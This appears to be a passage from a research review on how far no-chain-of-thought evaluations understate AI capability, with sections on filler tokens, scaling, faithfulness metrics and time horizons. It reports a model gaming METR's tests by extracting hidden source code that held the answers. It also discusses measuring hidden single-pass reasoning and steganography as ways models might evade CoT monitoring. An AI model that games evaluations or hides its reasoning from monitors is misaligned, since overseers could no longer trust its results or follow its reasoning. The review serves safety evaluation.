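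Extra width can still help. Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters on 3SUM, which asks whether any three items in a list add up to zero. Each item was a short tuple of digits, and the sums ignored carrying. Each dot can add a different pair, and the next layer can check whether any third item brings the total to zero. On lists of twelve, the model reached 100% accuracy with dots and 66%, close to chance, without them.

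Learning to use the dots was difficult, however. Models learned to when the training data also contained chains of thought that split the problem into independent pieces. When the chains resembled ordinary reasoning, in which later steps depend on earlier results, the skill did not transfer to dots. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had also gained nothing from filler in earlier tests, but Pfau and colleagues correctly warned against extrapolating that failure to larger models.

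*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports performance gains beginning with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Models had to answer immediately after either a filler sequence counting up from 1 or several copies of the question. The tests used 907 fairly easy competition problems because older, better-known sets seemed contaminated. Claude Opus 4.5 could immediately answer 80–90% of the problems in those older sets, regardless of difficulty. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found the effect in two openly available models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, neither of which had undergone reinforcement learning for CoT.

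| Task | Model | Immediate answer | With filler | With repeated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy competition maths | Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 51% | 51% |
| Generated arithmetic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 59% | 60% |
| Generated arithmetic | Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 32% | 68% |
| Recalling a number and adding to it | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% | – |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% | – |
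| System of equations | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% | – |

On the competition problems, Opus 4.5 scored 90.6% with 12,000 reasoning tokens. Filler added about 6 points, or 13% of the 45 that reasoning added. The rest of the gain must come from what the model writes, or from the serial steps that writing makes possible. Filler improved accuracy on the equations much more, but each problem required only a short chain of intermediate values, which the network may have enough layers to compute when given enough filler.

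Brauer and colleagues also examined DeepSeek V3's internal states to see where it calculated those values. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. With dots, the values appeared in successive layers, in the same order as in an immediate answer, but spread over the dots' positions, as they should be in a wider single pass. When they transplanted the states at the dots from one problem to another, the second problem's answer shifted towards the first's, so the model was using what it had computed there.

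"No CoT" therefore does not fully specify a test. If one laboratory repeats each question five times and another asks it once, their no-CoT scores are not comparable. Filler can also lower scores, as it did for Gemini 3 Pro on arithmetic. Later models became able to use filler even though no one has reported training them to, which is a small warning about successors.

### Where the gains fall

The broadest survey of CoT gains predates most reasoning models. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin et al., 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons of performance with and without CoT from 110 papers. CoT raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with CoT and 56.1 without it.

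Their own experiments, with 14 models and 20 datasets, showed the same pattern. The gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but were near zero on questions of common sense and reading comprehension. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, up to 95% of the total gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's output.

Sprague and colleagues then split symbolic problems into two stages, stating the problem in formal terms and solving it. CoT helped mainly with solving, as the theory would predict, because each step in that stage needs the result of the one before. Models did better still when they stated the problem formally and passed it to a separate solver program. A test without CoT or tools therefore lacks both of the obvious aids to the solving stage.

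Later studies of factual recall have undermined part of this picture. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that switching on reasoning consistently improved recall in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, even though CoT should hardly matter for recalling a single fact, which involves no chain of dependent steps. The models answered two sets of mostly simple factual questions up to 100 times each. Reasoning raised the chance that at least one answer was right, and the advantage often widened with more attempts. So repeated sampling did not make up for the missing reasoning, although it did in the tests of reasoning models that skipped their thinking stage, possibly because those models could still write out working in their solutions, while a factual answer may be a single name.

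Gekhman and colleagues traced the gain to two causes. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, its accuracy on one set rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the extra computation mattered, not just the switch into reasoning mode. Longer dummy text eventually stopped helping and never matched real reasoning. The larger cause was that the model recalled related facts, which made the right answer easier to retrieve. With reasoning switched off, the model regained most of the benefit when the researchers gave it a short list of those facts, leaving out any statements that disclosed the answer. However, false facts in the reasoning made a false answer more likely.

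In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how much knowledge a no-CoT test can miss. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it in the context of the original Wikipedia passage, and as known if the model could also answer four questions about it, in two phrasings and two directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the 2,150 facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without thinking. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but did not know without it. For a model that failed to recall 30 facts out of 100, that would be a gain of 12 to 20 percentage points.

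The earlier survey found little gain from CoT partly because its models were older and few had much training in reasoning. The question format probably mattered too, since many of the datasets were multiple-choice. Calderon and colleagues found that models struggled to answer questions that reversed the direction of a stored fact, but recognised the right answer among several options as easily as they did for direct questions. A multiple-choice test can therefore show a small CoT gain even on knowledge that models would struggle to recall in response to an open question.

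Even with reasoning turned on, a model may not recall everything it has stored. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt improved recall in GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, by a little over one point. The same instruction did not help with mathematics, which suggests that the models already reasoned about as well as they could in mathematics, but not when recalling stored knowledge.

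### Recall, planning and debugging

Capability thresholds concern abilities that combine these elements in different proportions. For factual knowledge, such as what a biological weapons test might ask about, a no-CoT evaluation should moderately understate a model's ability. The error should be small for well-known facts and multiple-choice questions, and larger for obscure facts, where Calderon and colleagues found some of the largest benefits from thinking. Dangerous technical details are more likely to be obscure than well known.

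How much chain of thought helps with planning depends heavily on the form of the answer. A model that writes a ten-page plan can build each paragraph on the ones before, so the answer itself partly serves as a chain of thought. Sprague and colleagues observed only a mild improvement when they had models plan their free-form responses first. But if a model must give only the best opening move, or the step at which a given plan will fail, it has to work through the consequences in one pass and could score far lower than it would with reasoning.

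Debugging should suffer most when the model has to name the faulty line at once. To find an unfamiliar error, it may have to follow a variable through dozens of assignments and function calls, where each value depends on the last, as in the ball-tracking problem but with more complicated rules. Li and colleagues found that CoT greatly improved performance on an abstract version of this task, in which a model calculates the output of a circuit gate by gate. However, they tested small models on artificial tasks, and a large model can recognise many familiar mistakes in real code without tracing anything. Evaluations without CoT should therefore understate capability most for new vulnerabilities that appear only after a long sequence of changes in a program's state, and these also matter most for a threshold on discovering attacks.

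## Why the gain depends on model size relative to task difficulty

How much a no-CoT evaluation understates an ability depends on the model as well as the task. Results from two early studies seemed to conflict on the effect of model size. CoT helped only large models in one study, but in the other it changed the largest models' answers less often than those of middle-sized models.

### Two findings that seemed to conflict

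*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang et al., 2022) compared two kinds of prompt. Both began with a few solved examples, usually eight for the maths problems. Each example in the standard prompt gave a question and its answer, and the chain-of-thought prompt added the steps in between. The models had no extra training and followed the format of the examples. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, which are the network's weights. The team tested five model families, including GPT-3 (350 million to 175 billion parameters), LaMDA (422 million to 137 billion) and PaLM (8 to 540 billion).

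On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters scored 4.0% with the standard prompt and 2.4% with chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting. The 175-billion model went from 15.6% to 46.9%. The team concluded that CoT starts to help at around 100 billion parameters and hurts most models under 10 billion. Small models wrote fluent but illogical chains, and often gave no answer that the marking program could read. The 100-billion threshold doesn't hold for every model, though, since PaLM gained 20 points on GSM8K at 62 billion.

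Control experiments suggested that the gain came from writing out the steps before the answer. The largest LaMDA model scored 6.5% on GSM8K with the standard prompt and 14.3% with CoT. It scored 6.4% when it wrote dots in place of the steps, and 6.1% when it gave its reasoning only after the answer.

A year later, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues asked whether the reasoning a model writes is what leads it to its answer. One of their measures was how often a model gave the same answer to a question with and without CoT. If the answers match, the model may have settled on its answer before it wrote anything. They applied this measure to eight multiple-choice tests, using a series of Anthropic models from 810 million to 175 billion parameters.

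The 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model on seven of the eight tests, and more often than every other size on six. Agreement therefore fell as models grew towards 13 billion parameters and rose beyond that, forming a U-shaped curve. The rise may not mean that CoT matters less and less as models grow. If it did, the error in no-CoT evaluations would shrink with each generation.

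### What agreement between answers measures

Agreement differs from CoT gain because CoT can change an answer from wrong to right, from right to wrong, or from one wrong answer to another. The gain is the share of questions that go from wrong to right minus the share that go from right to wrong, so a model can change many answers and gain nothing. The 175-billion-parameter model's answers depended on the written chain more heavily on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, than on six of the other seven tests, yet CoT raised its LogiQA score only from 42% to 43%.

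Answers with and without CoT can also agree closely either because the task is easy or because it is far too hard. The same model scored 96% on ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, both with and without CoT. Two sets of answers that are each 96% right must match on at least 92% of the questions. A model that can't do the task and always picks option A will also give the same answers with and without CoT.

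*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) checked how much of the U came from these two effects by repeating the experiment with three openly available model families: Pythia (70 million to 2.8 billion parameters), FLAN-T5 with the larger FLAN-UL2 (77 million to 20 billion) and Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion). The smallest Pythia model gave the same answer with and without CoT on 99% of ARC-Easy questions. Shuffling the options between the two conditions lowered its agreement to 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options. For the largest Llama 2 model, shuffling lowered agreement only from 91% to 89%.

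When the options were shuffled, the left-hand side of the U disappeared and agreement rose with model size. Accuracy explained 86% of the variation in agreement across models and tests (R² = 0.862), compared with 2.5% of the variation in the original measure.

Bentham and colleagues put more weight on a different correction, which divides agreement by how often a model picks the same letter after a shuffle. It gave an R² of 0.74, but part of that follows from the formula. An accurate model follows the content of the options, so it picks the same letter after a shuffle only about a quarter of the time, and dividing by this small number raises its result. The direct shuffle avoids this problem, so it is the better evidence here.

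The team could not test Anthropic's small models for the same bias towards a particular letter because Anthropic had not released them. Lanham and colleagues reported that models below 13 billion parameters gained little or no accuracy from CoT, so those models were in any case too weak to use it.

Correctness also complicates this kind of measurement. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared automatic measures of unfaithful reasoning with human judgements. Whether an answer was wrong identified unfaithful reasoning at least as well as any of the purpose-built metrics, and 69% of the cases that human annotators marked as unfaithful had wrong answers. An agreement score, by contrast, is highest for capable models that answer correctly, so it is safer to treat it as a sign of how easy a test is for a model.

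### Each model has its own ceiling

The natural explanation for the right-hand side of the U, given in the essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, is that larger models are smarter, so more of the problems are easy for them. This also reconciles the two studies. CoT raises the ceiling on what a model can do, and that ceiling varies by model. The problems on which CoT helps a strong model lie near the top of its range, where a weaker model would probably fail with or without CoT. The problems that the weaker model needs CoT to solve are ones the strong model can answer without it.

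The CoT gain should therefore rise and then fall as models get stronger on a fixed test, or as problems get harder for a fixed model. Lanham and colleagues plotted agreement, which is lowest where CoT changes the most answers, so their curve is U-shaped. A plot of the gain would be roughly that curve upside down.

The earlier study's PaLM results show both patterns. SingleOp and MultiArith are subsets of a larger set of maths word problems, with SingleOp problems taking one step and MultiArith problems taking several. Each cell gives the percentage score without CoT, the score with it, and the gain in percentage points.

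| Test | PaLM 8B | PaLM 62B | PaLM 540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SingleOp** | 41.8 → 46.6 (+4.8) | 87.9 → 85.6 (−2.3) | 94.1 → 94.1 (0) |
| **MultiArith** | 4.2 → 15.8 (+11.6) | 7.3 → 73.7 (+66.4) | 42.2 → 94.7 (+52.5) |
| **GSM8K** | 4.9 → 4.1 (−0.8) | 9.6 → 29.9 (+20.3) | 17.9 → 56.9 (+39.0) |

In every column, the gain is largest for MultiArith, the middle test. The gain on SingleOp is already past its peak, the gain on MultiArith peaks at 62 billion parameters, and the gain on GSM8K is still rising at 540 billion. A researcher who saw only the GSM8K row would conclude that CoT helps larger models more, and one who saw only the SingleOp row would conclude the opposite.

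Another result from Wei and colleagues shows that the peak moves as a task gets harder. They told models that a coin started heads up and that two people each flipped it or left it alone, then asked whether it was still heads up. LaMDA's largest model scored 49.0% without CoT, no better than chance, and 99.6% with it. The largest PaLM model could already do the task without CoT, so it had almost nothing to gain. But with three or four people, standard prompting failed and CoT again made a large difference.

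The evidence from addition problems is more mixed. Lanham and colleagues varied the difficulty by asking models to add 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits. Agreement rose with model size on each version, and at any given size it was higher for the easier versions, which fits the explanation. If the explanation holds generally, agreement should also start to rise at a smaller model size when the task is easier. Bentham and colleagues did not find this with Llama 2, where agreement was lowest at 13 billion parameters for both two-digit and three-digit sums. But they tested only three model sizes, too few to locate a turning point.

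### A worked example

A simple formula makes the pattern easier to see. Suppose a model has an ability *a*, a task has a difficulty *d*, and the chance of success without CoT is σ(*a* − *d*), where

σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

This logistic function is one half when ability equals difficulty. It approaches 1 when ability is much greater and 0 when it is much smaller. Suppose also that CoT adds 2 to the model's ability, so that

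CoT gain = σ(*a* + 2 − *d*) − σ(*a* − *d*).

For a model with ability 0, the results are as follows.

| Difficulty | Success without CoT | Success with CoT | CoT gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.982 | 0.998 | 0.016 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.982 | 0.101 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.381 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.462 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.381 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.101 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.016 |

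In every row, CoT adds 2 to the model's ability, which multiplies the odds of success by e², or about 7.4. The gain in score still ranges from less than 2 to 46 percentage points, because a score cannot go above 100% or below zero. The gain is largest when the task is one unit harder than the model's unaided ability, which puts the model one unit below the task's difficulty without CoT and one unit above it with CoT.

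The formula depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so making the model three units stronger has the same effect on the gain as making the task three units easier. This is why the gain follows the same curve whether the model or the task varies.

### Where the example is too simple

The formula treats the contribution of CoT as a constant, but for PaLM it varied with model size. Comparing the odds of success with and without CoT gives a rough estimate of this contribution. On GSM8K, the estimate was −0.2 at 8 billion parameters, 1.4 at 62 billion and 1.8 at 540 billion. On MultiArith, it was 1.5, 3.6 and 3.2. These estimates assume that all problems in a test are equally difficult, so the decimals mean little, but the increase between 8 and 62 billion is large on both tests.

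The MultiArith results also show how to separate the two effects. The gain fell from 66 points at 62 billion parameters to 53 at 540 billion. If CoT had also added 3.6 for the larger model, its gain would have been about 54 points. Nearly all of the decline therefore came from the larger model having less room to improve, rather than from CoT helping it less.

CoT should help stronger models more because errors accumulate over the steps of a chain. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time will complete an eight-step chain without error about 6% of the time. At 95% per step, it will do so about 66% of the time. Wei and colleagues read 45 wrong answers from the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model and found mostly misunderstood questions (20) and missing steps (18). The 540-billion-parameter model corrected a substantial portion of both kinds.

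The gain from CoT also varies between tasks, which matters more for testing. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM model had similar no-CoT scores on MultiArith (7.3%) and GSM8K (9.6%), but CoT raised the first to 73.7% and the second only to 29.9%. The formula doesn't capture this difference, because in it the no-CoT score alone determines the gain. The gain was even larger on joining the last letters of two names, where the largest PaLM model scored 7.6% without CoT and over 99% with it. No one could have predicted these CoT scores from the no-CoT scores alone, so a developer cannot correct a no-CoT result by adding a standard allowance.

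Finally, the formula never gives a negative gain, but real models sometimes do worse with CoT. On HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a text, CoT lowered the score of the 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model from 71% to 66% and the scores of all three Llama 2 models by 6 to 9 points. These scores were not near the ceiling. Writing out reasoning seems to hurt performance on this kind of task.

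### Two meanings of a gain near zero

A developer who finds no difference between test results with and without CoT may decide to leave CoT out of future rounds. Whether this is safe depends on why there was no difference. In the worked example, CoT adds 1.6 points at difficulty −4, where the model already succeeds almost every time, and the same 1.6 points at difficulty 6, where it almost always fails. On a test of 100 tasks, either gain would be too small to distinguish from noise.

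Now suppose the successor's ability is 3 instead of 0. On the easy task, it succeeds without CoT 99.9% of the time, so CoT can add at most 0.1 points. On the hard task, its score rises from 0.2% to 4.7% without CoT and from 1.8% to 26.9% with CoT. The gain from CoT on the hard task therefore grows from under 2 points to 22, but a developer that had stopped testing with CoT would see only the 4.7% score.

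The LaMDA models showed almost exactly this change. On MultiArith, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 5.2% without CoT and 2.4% with it, so CoT appeared to be useless or slightly harmful. The 137-billion-parameter model scored 7.6% without CoT, hardly any better than the smaller model, but 44.9% with it. Wei and colleagues concluded that standard prompting provides only a lower bound on what a model can do. They also warned that nobody could have predicted CoT's success in large models by extrapolating from small ones.

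The gain alone cannot distinguish a test that is too easy from one that is too hard, but the scores usually can. A score near 100% leaves no room for improvement. A score near the floor means that the gain may still be to come. For multiple-choice tests, the floor is the score from guessing, which is easy to overlook. AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra problems with five options, has a floor of 20%. The smallest Llama 2 model scored 22% on it both with and without CoT. The largest scored 26% without CoT and 35% with it, and the 175-billion Anthropic model scored 28% and 43%. The three no-CoT scores are all close to guessing, though the third model with CoT was clearly solving some of the problems. (The Anthropic result comes from a separate study, so the comparison is only approximate.)

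An average score can hide the problem. If half the tasks have difficulty −4 and half have difficulty 6, the model with ability 0 scores about 49% without CoT and 51% with it. Those scores look like results from a test of medium difficulty on which CoT makes no difference. The successor with ability 3 would score about 52% without CoT and 63% with it, and all the extra successes would be on hard tasks. Testers need to look at results task by task, or at least by difficulty level, before concluding that CoT doesn't help.

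A tester may also find no gain because CoT doesn't suit the task. Sprague and colleagues found hardly any benefit outside maths, logic and symbolic problems, and HellaSwag is a clear example of a task where CoT doesn't help. A larger successor may not gain on such tasks either. Testers can identify these cases by looking for a middling score on tasks of similar difficulty, with no gain from CoT across several model sizes.

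Poor elicitation can produce the same result. Wei and colleagues tried to write a CoT prompt that would get a model to reverse a list of five items. Two of them failed despite their best efforts, but the model solved the task perfectly with a prompt written by a third. In another experiment, CoT raised the score of UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, from 16.6% to only 19.1% on a set of word problems. When the researchers passed the equations in its chains to a calculator, the score rose to 42.7%. Many of UL2's chains must have been sound apart from the arithmetic, even though its score with CoT alone made the problems look too hard for it.

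Tests for capability thresholds are likely to be hard for the models that take them. Developers choose tasks that a model should not yet be able to do, and a model below the threshold will fail most of them. So when CoT makes no difference on such a test, it is most likely because the tasks are still too hard for the model with or without it. In that case, a successor could show a large gain on the same test.

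### Newer models

The early studies used models with no special training in reasoning. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, tested eight later models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. They asked each question 25 times with an instruction to answer directly and 25 times with one to think step by step.

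The step-by-step prompt generally raised the average performance of the five models without built-in reasoning. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved the most, by 13.5%, followed by Claude Sonnet 3.5 at 11.7%. GPT-4o-mini improved by 4.4%, which was not statistically significant. The three reasoning models barely changed, with o3-mini improving by 2.9%, o4-mini improving by 3.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash getting 3.3% worse.

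The results for reasoning models don't support the idea that CoT itself is losing its value, though the report's title could suggest it. These models often reason even when told to answer directly, so the experiment measured what a prompt adds to a model that is probably already using CoT. A gain near zero here doesn't show how the model would score with no reasoning at all.

CoT can make models less reliable on easy questions. Meincke and colleagues also counted the questions that a model answered correctly in all 25 attempts. By this stricter measure, Sonnet 3.5 still improved with the step-by-step prompt, but Gemini 1.5 Pro fell by 17.2%. CoT made answers more variable, so models occasionally missed questions that they would otherwise have got right every time. Even a small drop in accuracy has a large effect on this measure. A model that gets a question right 99.9% of the time has about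 a 98% chance of getting it right in all 25 attempts, but at 98% accuracy the chance is only about 60%.

This fits the finding, mentioned earlier, that a reasoning model did slightly better on the simplest problems when its thinking section was empty. The gain from reasoning can therefore be slightly negative on easy tasks. This loss is small on average, and it matters much less for a safety test than the gain a tester might miss on hard ones.

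*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) compared the accuracy of 11 recent models from six families with and without CoT. The models answered short puzzles whose answer was one of four letters, in five categories with three levels of difficulty each. In one category, a model had to multiply two large numbers and find the remainder after dividing the product by 4. In another, it had to start with a number and apply the same arithmetic rule three, five or eight times in a row.

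With CoT, nearly all the models solved nearly everything. The differences in CoT gain therefore came almost entirely from the scores without CoT, which varied a good deal. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could solve the multiplication puzzles without CoT, whereas most of the other models needed it. Almost all the models could solve simple elimination puzzles ("it is not A; its position is odd") without CoT, but OLMo3-32B and gpt-oss-120b gained a lot from CoT even there. Since gpt-oss-120b is not a small model by the standards of the earlier studies, parameter count is an imperfect guide to what a model can do in a single pass.

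Within a category, scores without CoT stayed about the same from the easiest level to the hardest, which seems to contradict the ceiling explanation's prediction that they should fall. But in the multiplication puzzles, at least, the levels may not differ in difficulty. A number's remainder after dividing by 4 depends only on its last two digits, so 381 × 350 reduces to 1 × 2, and a product of longer numbers reduces just as quickly. A model will find all three levels equally easy if it has learned this shortcut and will fail at all three if it hasn't.

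How testers count missing answers also affects the gain. Some models gave no answer when forced to respond immediately, and counting these cases as failures made CoT look more valuable, especially for OLMo3-32B and gpt-oss-120b. For Gemini 3.5 Flash on the longest repeated-rule puzzles, the same scoring made the gain negative, because the model often used up its token budget reasoning before it answered. A limited inference budget can therefore hide a gain that a larger budget would reveal.

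The models could solve almost all of these puzzles with CoT, so the experiment covers only the easy side of the curve, where the gain shrinks as models improve. If a model already scores close to 100% with CoT, a better successor's gain can only be smaller, so the present model's gain limits the successor's. But a developer can rely on this limit only for tests that the present model already passes, because the gain can still grow on tasks that it fails with CoT.

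## How far performance without chain of thought has fallen behind

Percentage scores track the CoT gain poorly over several generations of models, because any one test is too hard for the early models and too easy for the late ones. Time horizons instead measure ability by how long tasks take humans, which puts models from 2019 and 2026 on the same scale. Horizons for models that can reason and use tools have grown about twice as fast as horizons for models that must answer immediately.

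### From maths problems to 43 benchmarks

Ryan Greenblatt made the earlier no-CoT measurements in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, using 907 competition math problems. He had no human solving times for them, so he asked Claude Opus 4.5 to estimate how long each would take a typical qualifier for the AIME, a selective contest for American high-school students. When each problem was stated five times and Opus 4.5 had to answer immediately, it solved about half of those it had estimated would take three to four minutes. By these estimates, repeating the problem lengthened the no-CoT horizon by a factor of about 1.3 for models that can make use of repetition.

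*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), and to 43 benchmarks. The aim was to find out how much reasoning a model could do without revealing it to anyone monitoring its chain of thought. The benchmarks cover maths, coding, factual knowledge, tool use, and safety-related skills such as steganography (hiding a message in innocent-looking text). Some questions need a single-token answer, while others need longer text or many turns with tools.

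The team used prompts written for each benchmark and constraints on the output format so that no reasoning tokens came before the answer. They measured a question's difficulty by the average time a person needs to answer it with a calculator, paper and pencil, but no language model. Some benchmarks included these times, and the team ran small human trials to get them for others. For the rest, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the times after seeing examples of real ones.

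The researchers then fitted a logistic curve to each model's results. In the notation of the earlier worked example, it has the form

chance of success = σ(*β* × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)),

where *t* is the human time for a question, *h* is the model's horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as questions get longer. With a horizon of 3 minutes and an invented *β* of 0.7, the model would solve 80% of 45-second questions, 50% of three-minute questions and 20% of twelve-minute questions. A three-minute horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model fails at everything longer.

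The team also measured difficulty in reasoning tokens rather than human time. They ran o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, eight times on each question and recorded the fewest reasoning tokens it used to reach a correct answer. They dropped the questions it never solved, which lost little information because the models under test rarely solved those questions without CoT.

| | Difficulty in human time | Difficulty in o3-mini tokens |
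|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5's 50% horizon without CoT** | About 3 minutes | About 1,500 tokens |
| **Doubling time since 2019** | 373 days | 437 days |
| **95% interval for the doubling time** | 167–691 days | 341–571 days |
| **Projection for 2028** | About 7 minutes | About 3,700 tokens |
| **Projection for 2030** | About 25 minutes | About 12,000 tokens |

Ward and colleagues estimated the intervals by repeating the calculation 10,000 times, with a new sample of benchmarks, questions and runs each time. They allowed for errors in the human times but not in the token counts, which is one reason the interval for tokens looks narrower. The trend stayed roughly the same when they dropped any single model or added the benchmarks with longer answers and many turns. The doubling time within individual subject areas ranged from 246 to 387 days.

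### METR's horizons with reasoning and tools

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses the same kind of curve to describe models that have much more help. Each model works on a task over many steps in an agent scaffold, within token and time limits. Testers first try scaffolds on a small set of development tasks and fix spurious failures. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger test set. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them.

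For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the same tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. These people don't know the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could finish in two hours. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success also doesn't stop abruptly at the horizon. An earlier measurement put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

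The paper that introduced the measure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Using the old estimates for models from before 2023, it found a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period. The doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but did not change the trend much. Poleg, who charts METR's results, gives fitted doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023, with data up to April 2026.

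The most recent horizons are much less certain than the older ones. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours, but the confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Testers need tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes to estimate its horizon, and Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks in the set. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

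Cheating makes time horizons even harder to measure. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) often caught the model exploiting faults in the test, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if testers discarded those runs, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

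The organisation's further update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, though they agree with the trend since 2024. Progress was weaker on tasks that call for judgement. For instance, Newsroom America reports that when models had to design new AI evaluations, the organisation's staff found none of the designs useful.

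### The growing ratio

Horizons with and without CoT grew at a similar rate until GPT-4, released in March 2023. Ward and colleagues found that horizons without CoT fell behind afterwards. They think most of the improvement since GPT-4 has come from reasoning that models write out rather than from reasoning within a single forward pass. The similar growth in the early years is not surprising, since small models gained little from CoT.

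Greenblatt's maths scores show a similar gap for some models. The table lists them beside METR's January horizons, which predate the March correction. The maths scores are for problems shown once and answered immediately.

| Model | Maths score without CoT | Horizon with reasoning and tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 16.6% | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 5 minutes |
| GPT-5.1 (maths), GPT-5 (horizon) | 20.9% | 214 minutes |
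| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 23.3% | 60 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 101 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 320 minutes |

From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the horizon grew about 43-fold. The no-CoT maths score rose by less than 2 points, even though the later score comes from GPT-5.1, a slightly newer model than GPT-5. Anyone who tracked OpenAI's models only through this test would have missed nearly all of the change. Anthropic's models improved on both measures, but the maths score does not reliably show which company's models have the longer horizon. Claude Opus 4 scored 16 points higher than GPT-5.1, yet its horizon was half as long as GPT-5's.

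Some of the difference between the companies may come from the test format. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt could start the replies of Anthropic's models with the word "Answer:", but with the other models he could only put that word at the end of the question. Maths problems and software tasks also require different skills. Still, the difference in format does not explain why OpenAI's own models moved so little on one measure and so far on the other.

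The growth of the ratio follows from the two doubling times. Ward and colleagues use 182 days for the horizon with CoT, slightly less than the 196 days in the January release, and 373 days for the horizon without it. After *t* days, the first has grown by a factor of 2^(*t*/182) and the second by 2^(*t*/373). Dividing one by the other gives

ratio after *t* days = starting ratio × 2^(*t*/182 − *t*/373) ≈ starting ratio × 2^(*t*/355).

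The ratio itself therefore doubles about every 355 days.

This is a serious problem for a fixed correction factor. Suppose a developer measures a horizon of 2 minutes without CoT and 20 minutes with it, and so multiplies all later no-CoT horizons by ten. Two years later, its newest model has a no-CoT horizon of 7.8 minutes, which the developer corrects to 78. If the horizon with CoT doubles every 182 days, it would by then be about 320 minutes, four times the corrected figure. The developer could reduce the error by remeasuring the factor with each model, but the CoT horizon of a successor that arrived six months after the last measurement would still exceed the corrected figure by about 40%.

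The ratio's current doubling time is probably shorter than 355 days. If the two horizons grew at the same rate until GPT-4, almost all of the ratio's growth came after that. The next table keeps the no-CoT doubling time at 373 days and varies the doubling time with CoT.

| Doubling time with CoT and tools | Period or source | Doubling time of the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | Since 2019 | About 415 days |
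| 182 days | The figure that Ward and colleagues use | About 355 days |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | About 200 days |
| About 110 days | November 2026, second-hand | About 155 days |
| 89 days | Since 2024 | About 116 days |

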